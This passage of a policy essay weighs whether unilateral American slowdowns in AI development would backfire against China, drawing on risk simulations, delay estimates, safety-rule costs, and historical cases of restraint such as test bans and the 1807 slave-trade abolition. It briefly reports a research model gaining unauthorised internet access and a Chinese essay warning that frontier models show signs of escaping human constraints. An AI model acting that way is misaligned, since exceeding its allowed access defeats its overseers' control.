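The percentages are high because the scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single developer that does not slow down. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the comparisons between rows are more useful than the levels. In the middle column, a mutual 12-month pause devoted to safety lowers the risk to 27%, and a lone pause of the same length lowers it almost as much, because the leader still finishes first and understands its system better. In the right-hand column, the same lone pause barely lowers the risk, because the follower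 completes its own dangerous system later. Delaying the first system is enough only if that system can protect the world from the second.

Two of the policies make matters worse in the middle column. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build a dangerous system of its own. This result is the model's strongest support for the claim that American restraint could backfire. The harm comes from the timing of the restraint, since the follower never reacts to what the leader does.

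### What particular measures would achieve

Proposals for a slowdown differ greatly in how much time they would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimates for three of them, two of which Anthropic had adopted. A waiting period bars a company from using a new and more capable model for AI research until a set time has passed.

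| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The third measure is a six-week delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. It would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer waiting period also rests on generous assumptions, namely that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in a model.

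The six-week delay gains so little because other research continues, and the company can use any better methods it has found by the time the training run starts. A waiting period interferes each time a new model would help to build the next, which is presumably why the later milestone moves by more than the length of the waiting period. The estimates therefore depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. If it contributed little, keeping new models away from researchers would hardly matter.

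Even a five-month delay is shorter than the seven-month average lead. If the true lead is four months, a pass-through of 0.2 is enough to make a five-month delay fully effective. If the lead is two and a half months, the pass-through has to be 0.5. By this measure, none of the proposals is futile if all the leading American companies adopt them. A company that adopts one alone delays the first arrival only if it would otherwise have been first, and by no more than its lead over the next company.

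But Gan's rule requiring researchers to use older models is similar in kind to a waiting period, and in that simulation it raised the risk from 80% to 87%. The two delays may differ in length, so the result does not show that the 60 to 90 days that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would also raise it. It does mean that months gained are a poor measure of safety if the follower uses them to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

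Amodei opposes a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow down while keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that without China's cooperation. The formula supports Lifland on this point. With a lead of eight months, a five-year American delay would be fully effective only if p were at least 0.87, which is higher than the evidence on distillation supports. Lifland still wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

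### What China is aiming for

All these estimates of leads and delays assume that China is pursuing the same dangerous capability as the United States. Beijing's published plans, which focus on industry, and the documents that Reuters reviewed give some reason to doubt that. The government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to install in factories, and the documents contain no instruction to copy American models. A small model can schedule a production line even if it is far less capable than frontier models. If industrial use is China's main aim, the country may be further from superintelligence than its gap with the United States on general tests suggests.

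Some Chinese companies are plainly aiming higher. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it the largest model anyone had offered for free download. The Chinese government, which now cares mostly about factories, could also change its priorities, particularly if an American pause made the lead in AI look attainable.

Chinese officials have begun to describe advanced AI as a danger in its own right. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the American and Chinese governments were both voicing concern. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten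 human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

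An essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to be careful. The planned law will be better evidence once there is a text. Its standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems could limit how companies train their most capable models, or they could only require more paperwork for chatbots. If the law slowed Chinese developers for Beijing's own reasons, the American lead would grow, and American companies could slow down for longer on their own and still stay ahead.

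## What a country loses by holding back

A slowdown that gains time may still harm a country more than the extra time helps it. The loss premise covers two kinds of loss. A country suffers an absolute loss if restraint leaves it worse off than it would otherwise have been, however other countries are doing, and a positional loss if a rival gains on it.

Suppose two countries each have an income of 100. If one spends 2 on cutting its emissions, it is left with 98, which is 2 less than before and 2 less than the other country. If both spend 2, each is left with 98 and neither falls behind. A country that decides not to build a weapon saves money, but it may be in more danger if its rival builds one.

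A treaty that binds both sides therefore prevents most of a country's losses relative to its rival, but none of the losses it would bear whatever its rival did. It would satisfy someone who fears that China will pull ahead, but not someone who objects to higher electricity bills.

The costs of cutting emissions are mostly absolute. If climate policy made the British economy 1% smaller, people in Britain would be 1% poorer whether China grew quickly or slowly, and China would hardly be more able to threaten them. The main exceptions are costs to industries that a country needs in wartime, such as steel.

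### What early climate action has cost

Countries that taxed carbon early don't appear to have lost much growth. Metcalf and Stock (2023), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Europe's Carbon Taxes*, found no robust evidence that the taxes had reduced growth or employment. The French manufacturers covered by the European carbon market also cut their emissions without a detectable fall in output. Britain roughly halved its emissions between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80%. Those figures don't show how much the economy would have grown without climate policy, and part of the cut in emissions came from replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons.

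These averages include some losers. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and returned the revenue through cuts in other taxes. Yamazaki (2017), in *Jobs and climate policy*, found that the policy raised total employment slightly but reduced it in industries that use a lot of fuel and compete with foreign producers. Känzig (2023), in *The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing*, found that when European regulators tightened the supply of emissions permits, energy prices rose, economic activity fell for a time, and poorer households suffered most. The results may differ partly because several governments with carbon taxes used the revenue to lower other taxes.

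Most people notice the cost in their energy bills. Germany paid for its early solar panels and wind turbines through a surcharge on electricity, which reached 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, nearly a quarter of the household price. The government exempted many energy-intensive factories to keep them competitive, so everyone else paid more.

European industry pays two to three times as much for electricity as American industry, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Climate policy explains only part of the gap. At a carbon price of €70 a tonne, permits add about €25 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a modern gas plant. In 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries, the fuel for the same megawatt-hour often cost more than €200. Permits are still a real handicap for industries with strong foreign competition, such as aluminium.

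The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but this did not protect the jobs that Byrd worried about. The number of American coal miners has roughly halved since 1997, largely because power companies switched to cheaper natural gas.

A country that cuts emissions also keeps some of the benefits. Burning less coal and oil puts fewer fine particles into the air, which reduces heart and lung disease. In *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?*, Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) estimated what the 20 largest emitters should charge for carbon dioxide if they ignored its effect on the climate. The average was $57.50 a tonne, mostly because of cleaner air. Up to roughly that price, the average country in the group would gain from acting alone. A sceptic can reply that chimney filters remove much of this pollution more cheaply while leaving the carbon dioxide, and that the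 gain from pricing carbon is smaller where power stations already have them.

Countries that import fuel also save money by using less of it, and they become less exposed to shocks such as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The United States gains less from this because it produces more oil and gas than it uses.

### The case that coming second in AI would be grave

A country that holds back on AI also loses in absolute terms, because a year's delay postpones the benefits by a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.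 Competition with China hardly affects this trade-off, since a cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would also cure Americans.

The fear of China is a fear of positional loss. In June 2026 Bessent called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei agreed that it would be a grave danger, warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore wants democracies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

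The most serious version of this fear is that the leading country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The term became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, describes how such an advantage might arise. Superhuman hacking could cripple much of an enemy's forces, and new missile defences could undermine nuclear deterrence. Robots would build more robots, so the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

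The economic part of the argument depends on how long the follower waits for the same technology. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first is about ten times as large. But if the second gets the same technology one year late and then also grows by 30% a year, the first stays only 26% ahead.

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* identifies the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use powerful AI to cement authoritarian rule, and argues that democracies should lead so they can shape the rules for the technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

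An American lead in AI would do little for people inside China, because software that scans private messages and recognises faces is useful to the police there even if American companies have better models. A Chinese lead would matter more to people in other countries, if it let Beijing coerce their governments or supply the systems they depend on. The argument for an American lead also assumes that elected leaders would not use the same technology to stay in office.

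### Whether a lead would last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the competition has no finish line, because a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They think leaders who intend any of these should defend that aim publicly instead of talking about a race. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks.

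The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. The technology analyst Dan Wang compares this with AI in a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Sam Roggeveen, the article's author, replies that who got the bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if it had been Germany or Japan. Coming second, or even fourth, seems to have mattered less in the Cold War. How much a country loses by coming second therefore depends partly on how close the two sides are to war.

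A race can be dangerous even without a finish line. *AI Race*, which Prasad and Welch wrote around the time of the 2023 appeal for a six-month pause, compares AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany, in which a country had to avoid being weaker at any moment. They argue that if China moved ahead for a while and expected its advantage to fade, Xi might see a last chance to take Taiwan. This is a good reason to fear losing the lead, even temporarily.

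But the same reasoning counts against seeking an overwhelming American lead. If a shrinking window of opportunity tempts governments into war, China might attack before an American advantage became permanent. Bauschard raises this possibility, and Arbel and Tokson warn of a pre-emptive strike, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The danger is greatest if China believes America is about to gain the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner hoped for.

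The critics' other main argument is that rivals copy AI quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same type four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, stay exclusive for decades. They think AI is different because leads in those technologies depend on factories and practical manufacturing skill, while AI advances spread through papers, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

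Fast copying makes a lead less valuable, but it also makes the lead shorter, so a country that slows down loses it sooner. If the United States fell behind, it could not count on catching up by copying Chinese models. Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download, but they might stop once they were ahead.

Self-improving AI could make a short lead more valuable. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, because extra computing power has brought diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity would limit growth. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. A follower with self-improving AI would later speed up too. But if progress becomes twice as fast and the follower stays seven months behind, the gap in ability doubles. The lead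 would still be decisive only if that gap were large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence and the leading government were willing to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

### Models are only part of the competition

Who gains from AI depends on more than model quality. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that the competition is splitting into several fields, including the best models, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He expects the United States to keep its lead in advanced AI services while China gains in cheap models and physical machines. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

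Bauschard applies this point to Amodei's drones, arguing that a better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories, engineers and trained units that a drone force needs. China would gain a serious advantage from a system that could attack American infrastructure and that American systems could not detect or counter, but not from moving up one place in a ranking of models. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant, it is hard to see why the government that built it would still be in control.

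Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe China's huge expansion of electricity supply, which could help it narrow the gap with the US. But electricity is little use for AI without chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

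None of these critics says that losing the lead would be harmless. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, as in any important industry, and Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But their arguments suggest that the loss would usually be gradual and would depend heavily on what a country holds back from.

| Measure | American position in late 2026 | Rules that add 2% to training costs | Six-month halt in training new models |
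|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 7 to 9 times China's | Almost no change | Little change if companies keep installing chips |
| Ability of the best models | Months ahead | A few days lost | Up to six months lost, less if China slows too |
| Use in factories and machines | China is strong and may lead | Almost no change | Little change at first, since existing models stay in use |

### What safety rules would cost

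The 2% in the table comes from Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), in which he calculated how much the leading American safety bills would reduce the country's advantage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would make the largest companies publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

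Alexander first estimated the cost of the tests. Two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which puts the tests at no more than about a thousandth of the total. People in AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. The United States had ten times as much computing power as China, so:

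10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

American companies could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large. Alexander equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% cost would shorten the lead by three to six days.

The 1% figure for current bills comes from a few insiders' impressions, and delay is hard to express as a share of training costs. If testing held up each new model by a month, the United States could lose a month of its lead in released models even if the tests were cheap. Alexander also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would cut a tenfold advantage to about 3.9-fold, which would matter in a close race.

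Selling advanced chips to China would do more damage than that. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if chip smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if advanced chips were exported on a large scale. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have supported chip sales.

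Alexander doubts Sacks's hope that selling American chips to China would discourage it from making its own, because Beijing can buy American chips and subsidise Chinese ones at the same time. He also considers the argument that a smaller American lead would keep China from panicking and catching up faster. He points out that anyone who believes this can't also reject safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink the lead.

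A month after Alexander wrote, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Amodei takes the opposite view from Sacks on both questions, and wants to slow AI down while "holding the line on export controls". Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up.

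The ratio is slightly lower in late 2026 than the one Alexander used. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one, and Wang's November piece in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts it at about seven. A 2% cost would reduce these figures to 8.8 and 6.9, so the conclusion hardly changes. Chinese chipmakers are also unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

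Some safety rules could even widen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and those protections also matter against Chinese spies. Devices that track where chips are would help governments enforce a treaty and catch smugglers. But rules about how people use AI could do more harm than Alexander's 2%. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that called for yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Such duties discourage small organisations from adopting AI at all, and he thinks adoption is the part of the competition China is most likely to win.

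### Why a long pause is different

Alexander's calculation is about safety rules that make each training run slightly more expensive, so it doesn't apply to a long pause, which stops the runs altogether. Having nine times as much computing power won't keep American models ahead if nobody uses it to train new ones, and the US loses more ground each month that China continues.

The computing power would still help the United States recover. Parrack argues that it will become more valuable as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If American companies kept installing chips during a pause, they could progress much faster than their rivals once it ended.

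Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. If five American companies shared nine units equally, each would have 1.8 against China's one. A long pause could also weaken the incentive to buy chips, since investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models. If China and America both doubled their computing power every year, the ratio would stay at nine to one. If American investment stopped while China kept doubling, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to one after one year and about 1.1 to one after three. American companies' higher revenue would make such a collapse less likely. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

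AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues for slowing down but demands reciprocal restraint from China. Even a mutual pause might not preserve the balance. Alexander notes that if a treaty stopped both countries from building AI but let China keep developing chips, China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He expects China to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035 and probably to take a large lead after that. He therefore thinks a fair treaty would have to wait until China had caught up in chips, limit its chip development, or compensate the United States in some other way.

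## Whether one country's restraint leads others to follow

A country that holds back loses much less if its rival then does the same, but the response premise rules this out. Several cases test the premise, because governments have given up a weapon or a trade before their rivals agreed to do so. In one case the rival followed within days, and in another it went on to build more weapons.

### Osgood's small steps

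In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for getting a rival to follow one side's restraint, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other to respond with a step of its choice. The first side then carries out its step on schedule, without waiting for a promise, and in a way the other side can check. The next step can be larger if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage, the first side stands firm and has lost little, because no single step leaves it unable to defend itself.

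Osgood's method starts with unilateral restraint, but the later, larger moves depend on the rival reciprocating. He wanted the first side to keep making small moves for a while even without a response, because a suspicious rival will at first take any concession for a trick. In terms of Richardson's equations, the method lets us find out whether the rival reacts to our arms at all while giving up little.

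### Restraint that rivals answered

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. This restraint was conditional, though the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The United States gave up little, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon said his country would stop making strategic bombers. Just over six weeks after the speech, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty banning all but underground tests.

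The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a test of a theory like Osgood's and judged that it had largely worked. But Kennedy said in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev may have wanted a treaty anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev had fallen out with China. Leaving out underground tests also made a treaty easier to negotiate, because it ended a long dispute over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. Both countries later carried out more tests underground than they had in the atmosphere. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

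The fastest response came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced very similar measures eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed that July.

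Bush was offering something Gorbachev already wanted. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of its small, portable tactical warheads were scattered across republics about to become independent. Moving them to Russia made both sides safer. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose, since many could reach only newly reunited Germany and its neighbours. Russia had moved the tactical warheads out of the other republics by May 1992. But neither side inspected the other, and American officials have since accused Russia of not destroying everything it promised to. Most estimates put its remaining tactical warheads at 1,000 to 2,000.

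Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is the closest historical parallel to the argument about China. British ships were then carrying roughly 40,000 captives across the Atlantic each year. For almost 20 years, defenders of the trade had told Parliament that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in 1792 that the evil would never end if every nation waited for all the others to agree.

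Defenders of the British slave trade were partly right that other countries would take it over, but wrong to expect that France would. The British navy kept most French slave ships off the sea until the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders later expanded to supply Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1820s, ships were carrying about as many captives a year as before Britain's 1807 ban, and around three million people were taken from Africa after 1807. These totals don't show that other traders fully replaced the British, because Brazil and Cuba were growing fast and the trade would probably have been even larger if British ships had been competing for it.

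Few of the main slave-trading countries followed Britain's example willingly. The United States banned slave imports from 1808, but it passed its law in the same month as Britain and for its own reasons. Britain paid Portugal and Spain for treaties limiting their trade, stationed warships off West Africa, and sent its navy into Brazilian harbours in 1850. Brazil closed its trade within about a year of that. The last regular traffic, to Cuba, ended in the 1860s.

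Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years. That includes losses to British trade and sugar colonies as well as the naval patrols, so the figure depends on how much of the colonies' decline is attributed to abolition. They trace Britain's persistence to a religious movement at home, whose votes governments needed, rather than to any expectation of impressing foreigners. Britain also had a commercial reason to stop other countries' slave trade once it had given up its own. Its sugar planters could no longer buy captives and did not want their competitors in Cuba to keep doing so, just as European steelmakers who pay for carbon permits want a charge on imported steel.

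### Restraint that rivals ignored

In 1906, Britain's new Liberal government tried to slow the naval race with Germany. Its predecessor had planned to order four large armoured ships a year. The Liberals ordered three in the first year and said they would order two in the second, adding a third only if the peace conference at The Hague failed to limit armaments. Germany refused to discuss limits there, so Britain ordered the third ship. In 1908 it ordered two, bringing the total over three years to eight ships instead of the planned 12.

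Germany had decided to enlarge its fleet before Britain's first cut, and in 1908 it passed a law raising its building rate to four large ships a year and ordered twice as many as Britain. German leaders saw Britain's offer of equal restraint as a trick, because Britain had just launched HMS Dreadnought, the most powerful battleship in the world, and had by far the larger navy. Equal restraint would have preserved the British lead that Germany was building its fleet to reduce.

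The case supports the response premise, and perhaps the fear that a rival will speed up when it sees a chance to overtake, but it is weaker evidence for the loss premise. An alarmed British public demanded more ships, the government ordered eight in 1909 alone, and Britain still had a clear lead when war began in 1914. Its shipyards could build faster than Germany's, so it could make up for a few years of smaller orders.

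Gorbachev's restraint also went unmatched. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States stopped testing too. He extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

President Reagan's administration wanted to keep testing to develop new weapons and check old ones. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests shortly before the halt, and doubted that anyone could detect small underground explosions. To answer the second objection, Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in 1986. That August, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest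 American tests, but it dropped the measure before it became law. Soviet restraint had persuaded many American legislators, but not the president. Gorbachev announced a second halt in October 1991. Congress imposed a pause on American testing the following year, when the Cold War was over and the case for new warheads had weakened.

### A treaty and a secret programme

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He set no conditions, so this was unilateral restraint in the strict sense. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would be most useful to poorer countries, and that an American programme would show them how to make one.

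The Soviet Union seemed to respond very well at first. It dropped its insistence on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1972 it joined the United States in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. More than 180 states have now joined. But within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, to develop biological weapons on a larger scale than before. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

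The convention had no inspections, so a country could cheat easily and would struggle to prove that it hadn't. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work through double agents. If so, the United States gave up a weapon while persuading its rival that it had kept it.

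The United States probably lost little by its restraint on biological weapons, since its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack by another government. It may have gained more from other countries' restraint. Most governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention have never had a biological weapons programme, although many would not have started one anyway.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

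Economists have studied the same question with a game in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund. In the version used in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token in the fund pays each player 0.4. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

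The researchers asked 44 students how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. Half gave more when others gave more, though many of them did not fully match the others. About 30% gave nothing, whatever the others gave. The premise that one party's restraint won't change what others do therefore held for that 30%, but not for the half who gave more when others did.

With this mixture, going first is almost worthwhile for the leader. Suppose one player goes first and contributes all 20 tokens. That player gets 8 back, a loss of 12. Each token a follower adds returns 0.4 to the leader, so the leader breaks even if the three followers together contribute 30, half of what they have, and loses if they contribute less. At the break-even point, the group's total rises from 80 to 110, but all the gain goes to the followers.

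In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) tested a game closer to pollution. Players could invest in something that earned them money but harmed everybody in the group. When one player went first and set a good example, the others invested 13% less in the harmful option than they did without a leader, but this reduction was too small to solve the problem.

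An experiment in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) suggests one reason people follow a leader. Two players decided whether to contribute to a shared project, and in some rounds only the first knew what the project was worth. In those rounds, contributions were higher when the second player could see the first one's choice. When both knew the value, seeing the choice made hardly any difference. Followers seem to have treated the leader's contribution as evidence that the project was worthwhile, rather than simply repaying a kindness. In Brandt's model of pollution, a costly cut likewise convinces other countries that the harm is serious.

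A company or government that makes a sacrifice to slow down AI could likewise persuade others that the danger is real, but only if someone who didn't believe in the danger would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice. Students playing for small sums also had no reason to fear that the leader was trying to weaken them, whereas Beijing interpreted the American appeals of 2026 as an attempt to weaken China.

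### The AI slowdown of autumn 2026

In his 12 September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, which is the kind of move Osgood recommended. The commitment required little sacrifice and was easy to check, but it opened the company to inspection without slowing it down.

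The essay also called for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and for stopping smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

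These critics had a point about the essay's evidence. An American company that saw no danger in AI would still want its Chinese competitors to have fewer chips, so asking for chip controls did not show that Amodei was sincere. He can reply that controls lengthen the American lead, and that a longer lead leaves more room to slow down safely. This reply is consistent, but it describes a plan for slowing down without China and gives China little reason to join.

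Qi reported on 16 September that Ma Jihua, the analyst who accused American companies of wanting only others to slow down, also predicted that "No company will actually slow down". Four days later, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

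OpenAI had enough trouble with its own models to explain both of its pauses, so it was not necessarily following Anthropic. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says the later pause happened because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, before Amodei's essay appeared.

During a three-day visit to Washington that ended on 25 September, Xi Jinping said that AI must remain "always under human control". The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks by November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version used "AI". Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US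 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating.

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious the next day. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September, he repeated that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, saying this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good.

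Hours later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord's listed controls include no limit on the speed of development.

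Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). New American licence requirements for Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad took effect the day they met. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

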